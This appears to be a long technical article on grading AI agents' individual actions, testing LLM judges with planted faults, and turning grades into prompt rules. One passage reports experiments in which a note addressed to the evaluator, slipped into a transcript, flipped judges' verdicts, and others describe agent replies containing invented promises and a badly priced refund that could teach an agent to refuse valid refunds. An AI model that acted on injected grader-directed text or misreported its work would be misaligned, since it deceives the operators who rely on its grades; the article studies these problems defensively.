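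*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) found this mismatch in 181 diagnostic cases that a language model could solve when it had the complete file. In one condition, the model requested facts one at a time. In the other, it saw all the facts, but not the diagnosis, and picked the most useful ones. After three steps, the model's stated probabilities had shifted by broadly similar amounts in the two conditions (0.53 and 0.63 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions). But the probability of the correct diagnosis had risen by only 0.084 in the first, compared with 0.298 in the second. Entropy did not consistently track movement towards the right answer. Ling got the probabilities by asking the model for them, so they may not reflect exactly what drives its diagnoses.

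Several training methods don't use entropy. Like TRACE, *CIGPO* (2026) tracks the probability of the correct answer, and it would credit the tumour finding with log₂(0.5 / 0.1), or 2.3 bits. Zhang describes a similar method, IGPO, that uses the log-probability of success and therefore needs a reliable estimate of success at every turn. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards increases in the agent's belief in the correct answer and sets negative rewards to zero, so an agent can lose confidence without penalty and then earn credit for regaining it. *InfoPO* (2026) doesn't need the correct answer, because it credits an action by how much its result changes the agent's next decision, but a misleading result can change that decision too.

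Another solution is to judge the action before its result is known. The expected information gain averages over the results that the action might bring:

EIG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

Here b′ is the belief after the result. Suppose the examination is positive in 90% of patients with a tumour and 10% of patients with migraine. From a belief of 0.9 and 0.1, there is an 18% chance of a positive result, which leaves the agent at 0.5 and 0.5. There is an 82% chance of a negative one, which raises migraine to about 0.99 and leaves 0.095 bits of entropy. The expected gain is

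0.469 − (0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095) ≈ 0.21 bits

The examination gets +0.21 whatever the result. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) shows that expected gain is never negative if beliefs consistently follow the rules of probability, but notes that language model agents do not follow them perfectly.

The Process Grader reads the text and estimates in words whether a result narrowed the possibilities and whether an action using fewer resources would have done the same. It doesn't compute any of these quantities, but the formulas are still useful for checking the wording of a prompt. "Did this action reduce uncertainty?" refers to realised gain, so a literal grader could mark down the tumour finding. A question about expected gain would be "Before the result arrived, was this action likely to distinguish between the remaining explanations?"

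### Whether to judge with hindsight

He and colleagues tell the grader to "avoid hindsight bias" and to judge early actions by what was reasonable at the time, but the grader can see every later result and the final score. In their sample transcript, it marked a request for a neurological examination INEFFICIENT because the case record contained no such item, which the agent could not have known.

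In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how well such instructions work on a related task, writing lessons from finished runs. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log showing that one was more reliable. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model then used the log and the lesson to choose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

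Telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand cut the rate to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% with a different instruction, which used the same wording after successes and failures and let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time with the original instruction. A step grader also reads an outcome and judges the decision behind it, though Nakayashiki did not study step grades. A warning about hindsight will probably help but not solve the problem, so the grader should also have an explicit way to record that an action was sound but failed.

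Another reason for caution is that a grader sees the whole case, so the best question may look obvious to it when it was far from obvious to the agent. In Ling's experiment, with up to three requests, the model diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly when it chose the facts as it went, and 73.5% when it chose three facts after seeing the whole case.

Some schemes deliberately grade actions in hindsight, using what happened afterward. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, introduce JitRL, which stores graded actions in memory to guide later choices and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For text adventure games, they tell the evaluator to judge each action by its full chain of consequences. In Zork I, for example, a player in a deafeningly loud room must type "echo" to quiet it before taking a platinum bar. A grader limited to what the player knew would probably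 call that command pointless. *TreeHCA* (2026) also uses hindsight, returning to earlier points in a run and scoring decisions by how their continuations turn out. *ECHO* (2026) argues instead that credit should reflect how useful the evidence was given the agent's belief at the time, not just whether it appeared in a successful run.

The better choice depends on whether the same action will have the same result next time. The loud room in Zork I behaves identically in every game, so its outcome is worth learning from, but an outcome caused by one customer's bad mood is not. A shop's cases include both kinds of outcome, so its grader could judge separately whether the action was reasonable at the time and whether the result showed anything that will hold for other customers. The first judgment sets the grade, and the second goes into the written reason.

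### Labels, numbers and written reasons

For web tasks, Li and colleagues score each action from −3 to +3. The sign shows whether the action was useful or harmful, and the size shows how certain the evaluator is. An action gets +3 if the evaluator is sure it was useful, +2 if there is some doubt, and +1 if it might have been useful, and harmful actions get negative scores in the same way. Actions get zero if they had no real effect, if the agent immediately undid their effect, or if the evaluator can't assess them. The evaluator also writes down what happened and whether to repeat or avoid the action.

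Including certainty in the score gives doubtful judgements less weight. If p is the probability that the action helped, and help counts as +1 and harm as −1, the average is 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p = 0.95 but only 0.2 when p = 0.6. The scale resembles this average, which treats all benefits as equal in size. In the shop, an evaluator may give +3 to a polite closing message because it is certain the message helped slightly, and +2 to asking a customer to tighten the bulb because it is only fairly confident that this avoided a refund. An updater that compared the two numbers would rank the closing message higher, though it helped less.

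The negative scores have the same weakness because the scale groups harmful actions with useless ones. An unnecessary page reload and the deletion of a customer's account can both get −3. The scale also doesn't measure efficiency, except when the evaluator scores wasteful actions as useless.

*Efficient Agents* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines even more criteria in one number. Its judge scores each step from 0 to 10 for progress, severity of errors, efficiency, repetition and use of earlier reflections. A step with a minor error scores 3 to 5, and one with poor, inefficient progress scores 3 or 4, so a 4 alone doesn't identify the problem for an updater, though the judge's written analysis may. Wang, Hu and colleagues used the scores to choose among proposed steps on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Allowing up to four proposals per step raised accuracy only from 53.3% to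 53.9% and increased the number of tokens by a third.

The form of the grade determines which information reaches the updater. Coarse labels hide differences in size. With the thresholds above, free actions that gain 0.51 and 1.5 bits get the same label, while one that gains 0.49 gets a different one. He and colleagues accept this loss because small errors by the grader then change fewer labels. An updater can count their labels but not average them, because the labels have no natural order. INEFFICIENT, for example, is not clearly better or worse than LOW_YIELD. Numbers can be averaged over many cases, but they don't record the cause and may suggest a precision that the grader doesn't have. Written reasons do record the cause, but they are hard to compare across hundreds of cases, and a fluent reason can be wrong. A label for each question plus a short reason loses less information than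 any of these alone.

### Decisions to fix before grading begins

The designer first has to decide what counts as one step. EvoClinician grades each turn, which is one question, one test or the final diagnosis. Grading each turn can separate actions that only work together. If the shop allows refunds within 30 days, the agent needs both the policy and the purchase date to know whether the customer qualifies. Whichever lookup comes second seems to remove all the uncertainty, and the first seems to achieve nothing. The shop should grade the pair as one step. A step can also be too large. If a message contains five questions, a single grade can't show that four were useful and one was intrusive.

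Grades for individual actions also don't account for useful actions the agent failed to take. In 64.6% of Ling's cases, six requests did not uncover the fact that the model later ranked as most useful. When Ling added such a fact to cases with a wrong diagnosis, it corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than a comparison fact from the same case did. The grading scheme therefore needs to let the grader name an important missing action, preferably when it judges the agent's decision to stop.

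The cost table needs as much care as the prompt. The sample table from He and colleagues assigns 15 units to a complete blood count, 20 to a metabolic panel and 1,200 to a head scan. It also lists alternative names for each test, so that an agent can't avoid a cost by rewording its request, and gives unknown tests a fixed default cost. A shop's table might count staff minutes and the customer's time. It should probably leave out the refund itself, or the grader may treat every valid refund as a high-cost action and the agent may learn to refuse them. If the units change, β has to change too.

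The grader should record safety in a separate field before grading usefulness or efficiency. The shop could define a safety violation as any action that changes an account without the customer's request, reveals another person's data or exceeds the agent's authority. The overwritten address in the earlier lamp case would then count as a violation, however smoothly the rest of the conversation went. Counting a skipped required check as a violation would also help protect checks that rarely find anything.

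The last decision is whether the grader should see the final score. The score helps it find the action that caused a failure, but may also influence every other grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether information about earlier evaluations shifts a judge's scores. In the case where it tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. Letting the judge check the facts may not prevent such influence either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a negative verdict, which was false, from a supposed expert. That judge scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

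A shop can get most of the benefit of the score by grading in two passes. In the first pass, the grader sees one action and the history before it, but not the action's result, later events or the score, and judges whether the action was reasonable. In the second, it sees the whole run, S and the costs, and explains what caused the outcome without changing the first grades. The eight-action lamp case takes nine model calls this way instead of one, so a busy shop might reserve two-pass grading for failures, safety flags and a random sample of other cases.

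## Testing the grader before relying on it

The shop now has a grading prompt, but the operator does not know how often its grades will be right. Staff could grade a sample of actions by hand, but that is slow. A faster test is to plant a mistake in an otherwise correct run, so that the operator knows in advance which action the grader should mark as wrong.

1. Produce clean runs. A script that follows the shop's policy in a test copy of its systems can do this.
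2. Copy each clean run and change one action, for example by deleting the order lookup. Replay the edited run so that every later result comes from the system.
3. Decide which labels count as a flag. Then grade both versions in shuffled order, with the same prompt and settings.
4. Count the flags on the faulty runs and on the clean runs they came from, separately for each kind of fault.

The difference between the two rates is the grader's paired discrimination:

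Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader that flags everything scores 0. Both would score 1 on recall, the share of faulty runs flagged.

### Planted faults at a support desk

Mohammadi (2026) ran this test in *trajectory-judge* on a simulated refund desk. A fixed script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. Like a real payment system, the simulated one will refund an order that nobody has checked, so skipping the check causes no error message. The test set has 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the case still ended with the correct refund or escalation.

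Two of the judges used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and had to grade the reply. The step judge received every thought, tool call and result, and had to check each step against the written procedure.

| Fault | Change to the clean run | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
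| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 100% |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a made-up product code | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped check | Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 100% |
| Ignored result | Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 100% |
| Early stop | Stops before resolving the case and sends a holding message | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | 50% | 18% |
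| All faults | | 61% | 86% |
| Clean runs | None | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was only +0.16, although it seems to catch most faults. For the wrong tool, the invented argument, the skipped check and the ignored result, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge could not tell the two versions apart. Its recall on these faults depended on the type of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer orders. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occurred only in refund cases, where the judge flagged many runs anyway.

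Pairing corrects for this by comparing each faulty version with its own original. Mohammadi had grades for both versions of 251 faults. The reply-only judge flagged only the faulty version in 43 pairs and only the clean version in 2, so Δ = (43 − 2) / 251 = 0.16, or 16 points. Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall gives 61 − 33 = 28 points, which is too high because the faults were more common in the refund cases.

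The step judge had a paired discrimination of +0.83, with no false alarms in 100 clean runs. A smaller step judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. An operator who looked only at recall would have chosen the smaller judge, because its recall of 99% was the highest in the study, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

Eight simple programmed rules caught every invented argument, skipped check, ignored result and early stop. They missed the wrong tools and invented promises because no rule required tools to be used in a particular order or checked the reply. A shop could run such rules before calling a model.

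### What the step judge missed

Invented promises accounted for 41 of the step judge's 43 misses. It caught a false apology voucher all 8 times, but the other three false sentences only once in 42 runs. In one case, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported the run as clean with a confidence of 0.92.

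A majority vote of three judgements tripled the time and didn't help. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them, none of the three judgements had flagged the run. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the log might work better, though Mohammadi did not test one.

The two 14B judges differed in both their instructions and the input they received, so a follow-up experiment varied these separately. A judge given only the reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, even when instructed to check each step. A judge given every step but instructed to grade the reply had a paired discrimination of +0.69 on those faults, compared with +1.00 when it was instructed to check each step. It missed 44 of 50 wrong tools and 18 of 50 invented arguments. A grader therefore needs both the whole transcript and a prompt that directs it to check each action.

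The follow-up also showed that verdicts can change even when the prompt and the model stay the same. With a newer version of the software that ran the model, the reply-only judge's verdict changed on 111 of the 400 runs, and the step judge's on 8. An operator should repeat the test after updating that software.

The figures come from one simulated desk and two small models, and each faulty run contains a single planted mistake. To see how real mistakes differ, Mohammadi ran the 14B model as the agent on 60 cases. The programmed rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The step judge flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. None of the planted stops did this. A shop should therefore add mistakes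 from its own logs to the planted ones.

### When faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty. In a working shop the share may be closer to 5%, which changes the meaning of a flag. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are faulty:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of runs with a fault. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 runs have a fault. The step judge would flag about 428 of them. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, and if its true false-alarm rate is zero, its precision is 1. However, the 95% interval for that rate extends to 3.6%. At 3.6%, the judge would also flag about 344 of the 9,500 clean runs, and its precision would be 428 / (428 + 344) = 0.55. At the rates measured in the test, the reply-only judge's precision would be 0.09.

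More clean runs narrow this uncertainty. If a judge raises no false alarms in n clean runs, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). With the same recall and 5% of runs faulty, a precision of at least 0.9 requires f to be at most about 0.5%. Showing this takes about 735 clean runs without a false alarm, which is practical when a script produces the runs.

Grading each action separately gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct actions, and its errors are independent, then 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of eight-action runs in which every action is correct will contain at least one false flag. Each false flag could become a prompt rule or a memory entry.

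### Agreement with people

Planted faults test the grader only on mistakes that the operator thought of. Comparing its grades with human labels on ordinary runs tests it on other mistakes and shows whether it recognises useful actions.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 67,264 human labels on the steps of agents that operate a desktop computer. Each of the 305 tasks has several subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Annotators marked which subgoal a step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer independently labelled the same steps, which gives a human standard for the judges.

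The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting.

| Question about the step | Human reviewer | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
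| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Average | 95.4 | 82.0 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising completed work but much worse at recognising progress, the closest of these questions to usefulness. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective. For example, a code edit that adds a function but also introduces a bug could reasonably be graded as progress or not. But people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them, so ambiguity can't explain the whole gap.

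The judge marked subgoals as infeasible less often than people did, and more reasoning widened the gap. People did so in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at the maximum setting. A grader with this bias might give good grades to a shop's agent that keeps trying to issue a refund the payment system cannot make. Using a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced the cost of the whole benchmark from $250 to about $15. The average score fell only to 75.7, but the score on progress fell to 52.8, which an operator who compares graders by their average could overlook.

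Side effects are even harder to grade. AgentRewardBench is a set of web-agent runs with expert labels for success, needless repetition and unintended side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) retested current judges on 292 of these runs. General language models scored an F1 of 84% to 90% on repetition, but only 27% to 34% on side effects. The side-effect scores are rough because only 19 runs had side effects. The judges also saw the final page as shortened text, without screenshots, so some side effects may not have been visible.

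A grader for the lamp case might therefore notice a repeated order lookup and miss the overwritten address. Planting many unwanted account changes would show how often the grader misses them. Letting it inspect the account may help. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that judges with access to tools and the environment scored an F1 of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than judges without that access. Their labels mark whole tasks as successes or failures, so the result does not show how much access improves the grading of single actions.

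### Length and text aimed at the grader

A grader may also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) repeated sentences in good answers and asked a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between the original and padded versions. The model chose the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). With so few comparisons, the size of the difference is uncertain.

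KC also defines a version for agents that inserts repeated steps into a run, but reports no results for it. The shop could try this with its own grader by repeating an order lookup. The extra lookup should get a poor grade for efficiency, while the other actions' grades should stay the same. Padding a customer message with repeated sentences should not improve the message's grade.

Customers write part of every transcript, so they can include messages aimed at the grader. Subramanian took pairs of answers, added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse one, and counted how often this reversed a correct verdict. The rate was 0.4% to 2.3% for the four general language models and 0% to 49% for the 14 decision models. It was 23.3% for Jev 1.14, a later version of the decision model that scored agents' steps in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. The test used single answers, but an operator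 can adapt it to agent runs by placing a similar note in a test customer's message and checking whether any grades change.

### Grading before the result is known

Hiding an action's result from the grader reduces hindsight bias, but it also removes evidence. *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge actions without seeing their results. Its Action Judge benchmark has 3,000 decisions from web search, command-line work and software engineering. The judge sees the task, the history and the proposed action with the agent's reasoning, then labels the action critical, exploratory or noisy (unlikely to help).

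The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored a macro-F1 of 59.9, while a model that Sun and colleagues trained for the task reached 70.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also produced the labels, when it could see the whole run. Sun and colleagues kept only decisions on which its three attempts agreed, and had another model review them. When the result was hidden, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched those labels for only 60.8% of decisions, compared with 45.5% for answering "noisy" every time.

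Part of this gap may come from how the labels were made rather than from the judge's mistakes. The labels reflect what an action ended up contributing, and an action that was sensible when taken can prove useless. They also come only from successful or high-scoring runs, and no person checked them using only what the judge could see. If the shop's first grading pass is meant to assess whether an action was reasonable at the time, its human labellers should see the same history as the grader and nothing later.

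Imperfect judgements made this way can still be useful. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent succeeded 37.1% of the time. Success rose to 48.3% when the trained model replaced the actions it judged noisy, compared with 40.8% when it replaced randomly chosen actions at the same rate.

### Detecting a fault, locating it and measuring its effect

A grader has three tasks: detecting that something in the run went wrong, locating the action responsible, and estimating that action's contribution, or advantage. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

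Planted faults directly test whether a grader can detect mistakes and, under easy conditions, whether it can locate them. When the planted mistake was an action the agent had taken, Mohammadi's step judge named the right step for all 209 faults it detected. However, it gave the wrong fault type for 74 of the 257 runs it flagged correctly. These errors matter when an updater writes rules from the grader's reasons. *C2-Faith* (2026) applies a similar paired design to chains of reasoning and scores detection and location separately.

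Finding the faulty step is much harder in runs that failed on their own. Researchers call this task failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error makes the system fail. *ReCast* (2026) tested recent models on two benchmarks and found that, when prompted to go through a run step by step, they identified that step only about 11% to 32% of the time.

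*FALAT* (2026) searches backwards and forwards along the dependencies between steps. Its best version found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. On the hand-crafted set, a version of the method came within five steps of the correct one 53.4% of the time. Using a stronger model without the search did not reliably solve the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested on its own, scored 38.8% and 18.9% on the two sets respectively.

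One reason, noted in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), is that later steps inherit the original error and can look worse than it. Suppose the support agent opens the wrong customer's order at step 2 and refuses a valid refund at step 6. A grader may blame the refusal, and the updater may then write a rule about refusals when the agent needed one about checking order numbers.

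Some evaluations, including *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also count an answer as correct if it falls within a set number of steps of the right one. This is reasonable when a person will read the surrounding steps, but an updater that uses only the step the grader identifies needs the exact one.

Locating a faulty action exactly does not show how much it affected the outcome. Skipping the eligibility check is a fault whether or not the customer had a valid claim, but if the claim was valid, skipping the check may not have changed the refund. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) explains that when a grader reads the whole run, the later steps can bias its estimate of an action's effect, because those steps are partly consequences of the action.

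*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures an action's contribution by rerunning the task from just before that action and letting the agent choose again. For actions that matter only in combination, such as looking up both the policy and the purchase date, it estimates Shapley values, which average an action's effect over different combinations of the other actions.

Few studies have compared model judges with a measured value of this kind. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) comes closest, using the reward an agent went on to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Two judges were more accurate when they compared two situations directly than when they scored each one separately. The stronger judge gave mostly extreme scores, so it tied about half of the pairs it should have ranked. Accuracy was modest even for direct comparisons, partly because the reward did not fully match the goal the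 judges had been given.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) found that, in household tasks, the type of step explained 39% of the variation in a decision model's scores, while the outcome of the run explained 7%. The scores' weak link to the outcome does not show that they accurately measure each step's contribution.

A team can test how well its grader judges contribution by choosing some decisions in a simulator, measuring their advantages with repeated runs, and checking whether the grader ranks them in the same order. A margin of 0.1 requires 384 runs per decision, so testing 20 decisions would take 7,680 runs.

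## Turning grades into prompt rules

An updater turns judgements about one finished task into instructions for future tasks. Suppose the shop's grader labels an order lookup HIGH_YIELD because it showed that the customer had bought the lamp two weeks earlier. The updater could write the prompt rule "When a customer reports a broken item, look up the order before offering a remedy." If the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility, the updater could write a guard rule to prevent that mistake: "Before issuing a refund, check that the order is eligible."

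The updater can take the action in each rule straight from the transcript, but it has to guess the condition. The grade covers only one lamp and one customer, so the lesson could apply to all lamps, all broken items or all purchases.

### How EvoClinician edits its prompt

EvoClinician's prompt consists of a fixed base instruction and a list of short rules. After each case, the Evolver receives the current rules, the transcript, the step grades with their reasons, the final score and the costs. It can add, delete or merge rules, with instructions to raise future scores and lower costs without making the agent less safe.

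An action labelled HIGH_YIELD may lead to a rule such as "for symptom X with time course Y, ask about Z before ordering imaging". INEFFICIENT and CRITICAL_ERROR actions may lead to guard rules. One example requires the agent to state, before ordering a test, which decision the result would change and whether a cheaper test would answer the same question.

He and colleagues also limit what the Evolver can write. Rules must be short and describe something the agent can do. They must not identify a patient, so a rule can refer to "acute chest pain" but not to a named person. When the list exceeds its maximum length, called the rule budget, the Evolver merges or removes the least useful rules, judging usefulness by how often the grader cited each one in recent cases. A shop's updater might merge "Ask for the order number before discussing a refund" and the same rule about replacements into "Ask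 for the order number before discussing a remedy."

The number of times the grader cites a rule is a weak measure of the rule's usefulness. A rule about recalled electrical goods might come up only twice a year but prevent a fire, while a rule about greetings comes up in every conversation. A rule that prevents bad actions may also go uncited, because it leaves the grader no bad action to comment on. The published grader prompt doesn't include the rule list or an instruction to identify which rules an action followed, so anyone who copies it has to add a way to count citations.

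### Case 731

He and colleagues publish one case in full. A 36-year-old woman had experienced dizziness, blurred vision, nausea and vomiting on and off for 18 years. The attacks had become more frequent, and she also had tingling at the back of her head. The agent took eight turns.

| Turn | Action | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether head position, coughing or straining makes the dizziness worse | No clear triggers; unsure about position | LOW_YIELD |
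| 2 | Asks about headaches, balance, weakness and numbness | Repeats the known symptoms; unsure about others | LOW_YIELD |
| 3 | Requests a neurological examination | Not available | INEFFICIENT |
| 4 | Orders a CT scan of the head | A dense, irregular mass at the back of the skull | HIGH_YIELD |
| 5 | Orders an MRI scan | A mass about 5 cm across in the cerebellum, with a cyst and nodules | HIGH_YIELD |
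| 6 | Tests the spinal fluid for two tumour markers, AFP and beta-HCG | Both negative | HIGH_YIELD |
| 7 | Orders an analysis of the fluid in the cyst | Protein and fat levels; no melanin | HIGH_YIELD |
| 8 | Submits "mature cystic teratoma in the posterior fossa" | Matches the recorded diagnosis | HIGH_YIELD |

The Evolver added two rules. The imaging rule is to order the imaging report first when imaging shows a mass inside the skull, and it includes the instruction "do not request exam items that are not recorded". The tumour-marker rule is to consider AFP and beta-HCG, when available, for cystic lesions inside the skull, because these markers help distinguish types of germ cell tumour.

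The Evolver also stored one memory entry. Its context describes an adult with a long history of dizziness and vomiting, possible symptoms from the back of the skull, and no examination on file. The action is the CT scan, the outcome is the dense mass, and the grade is HIGH_YIELD because the scan showed the mass's location and density.

The imaging rule appears to teach the agent about the simulator instead of medicine. This is an interpretation of the published transcript that He and colleagues do not make. Their simulator, Med-Inquire, takes its cases from medical journals, and its examination component returns only findings in the case file. The grader marked turn 3 INEFFICIENT because the file had no neurological examination. In a clinic, a missing examination usually means nobody has done one yet, which is a reason to do it. Checking this patient's balance, coordination and eye movements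 would take minutes and could help a doctor decide how urgently she needed a scan.

The agent cannot see the file, so it can follow the rule only by learning which examinations journal reports tend to leave out and no longer requesting them. The simulator also makes examinations look more wasteful than questions. If the file lacks an answer to a question, the simulated patient makes up a plausible one, but if it lacks an examination, the agent gets only "not available".

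The rule has problems even within the simulator. The agent's base instruction is to take a history, do a focused examination and try low-cost screening before expensive tests, unless the problem may be urgent. The agent was following this instruction at turn 3. The rule's condition doesn't fit that turn either, because no scan had yet shown a mass. Once a scan has shown one, it is too late to order imaging first.

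The tumour-marker rule is more useful because its condition and reason are both medical, but it omits a risk. Doctors usually collect spinal fluid with a needle in the lower back, which can be dangerous when a large mass raises the pressure in the skull. The simulator returns the result without a procedure, so the grade doesn't reflect this risk either.

A shop's updater could make the same mistake if the test system had no photographs. Every request for one would fail, and the updater might write "Do not ask for photographs", although real customers can send them. The grader needs a separate label for requests that the environment could not answer, and the updater should not write rules from requests with that label.

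### Rewriting after reading the whole transcript

Some updaters work without step grades. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave its updater the full transcript of a game, including the change in score after each command, and the updater inferred which decisions mattered. It then revised the prompt, the memory, settings such as temperature (how random the model's choices are), and the routines that control how the agent consults its memory. For example, if the agent kept walking in circles, one update could add a rule against repeated moves and raise the temperature.

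The experiment used six text adventures from the Jericho collection. The agent played each game repeatedly from the same starting point and was graded on the share of the maximum possible score it earned across all attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, EvoTest averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for EvoPrompt (which evolves only the prompt), 0.32 for Reflexion, and 0.11 for an agent that never changed. EvoTest was the only method that won any games, but it reached only 0.14 on Zork I. Removing the prompt edits cut its score on Detective from 0.94 to 0.52, a larger drop than removing any other part caused.

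These results show that a capable model can find useful lessons without a grade for every action. The setting makes this easier, because the score often changes right after a good move and, as in the Reflexion experiments, the agent retries the same task.

EvoTest writes several new versions of the agent after each game and decides which version plays next by calculating a score for each:

score = μ + β√(log N / (1 + n))

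Here μ is the version's average result so far, n is the number of games it has played, N is the total number of games, and β sets how much to favour versions that have played few games. Suppose an old version has averaged 60 over five games, while a new one scored 90 in its first game and then 20 and 10, an average of 40. With β = 10, the old version scores 65.9 and the new one 47.2, so the old one plays next, whereas a system that judged the new version only by its first game would have kept it.

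When He and colleagues replaced this formula with a greedy choice, the Detective score fell from 0.94 to 0.68. The agent sometimes committed to a version that had done well once by luck, and the agent's scores then dropped sharply. The published formula compares only the latest version and the versions derived from it, so anyone who builds this safeguard has to keep older versions available.

### Keeping several candidate prompts

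*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves prompts using practice tasks that the system can run many times. It runs a small batch and collects the transcripts, the scores and any text from the scoring, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria. A model reads this material and rewrites one prompt. If the system has several prompts, such as one for searching and one for answering, GEPA revises them in turn. The model therefore assigns credit to one component at a time, which is more specific than judging the whole run but less specific than grading each action.

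The new prompt then runs on the same batch. If it scores better than the old one, it joins a pool of candidates and runs on a separate validation set. To choose which candidate to revise next, GEPA looks for prompts that are the best on at least one validation task. Suppose a shop has three candidates and three validation tasks:

| Prompt | Broken lamp | Late parcel | Wrong size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
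| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 50 | 63 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 55 | 65 |

GEPA would revise A or B, and would pick A twice as often because A leads on two tasks. It would not revise C, which has the highest average but leads on no task. A and B may each contain a lesson that a compromise like C lacks. When the search ends, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average, so it could still return C. In a test on four benchmarks, this way of choosing raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the best prompt so far.

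Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. Training the same model's weights with GRPO raised it to 48.9 and took 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA took about 3,900 on average. GEPA used most of its runs for validation, which is feasible with practice tasks, but a deployed agent could do the same only with a set of test cases.

Uses of GEPA in 2026 had mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 5.6 points from 85.2%, partly by specifying the expected answer format. This result came from one optimisation run, so another run might do worse. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) applied GEPA to the instruction for assigning problems to expert programs. In the version with the most context, accuracy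 rose by 1.5 to 3.4 points in three settings and fell by 0.4 points in another.

GEPA can help even when the starting prompt is already fairly good. In *AdaGEPA* (2026), the standard version added 3.2 points to the score of a prompt that GEPA had already optimised. But *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make a model endorse people's actions about as often as human respondents did, and with a budget of about 8,000 evaluations it found no instruction better than the original.

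### Editing one item at a time

An updater that rewrites its whole text can delete most of what it has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites a single set of notes. When the notes contained 18,282 tokens, the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

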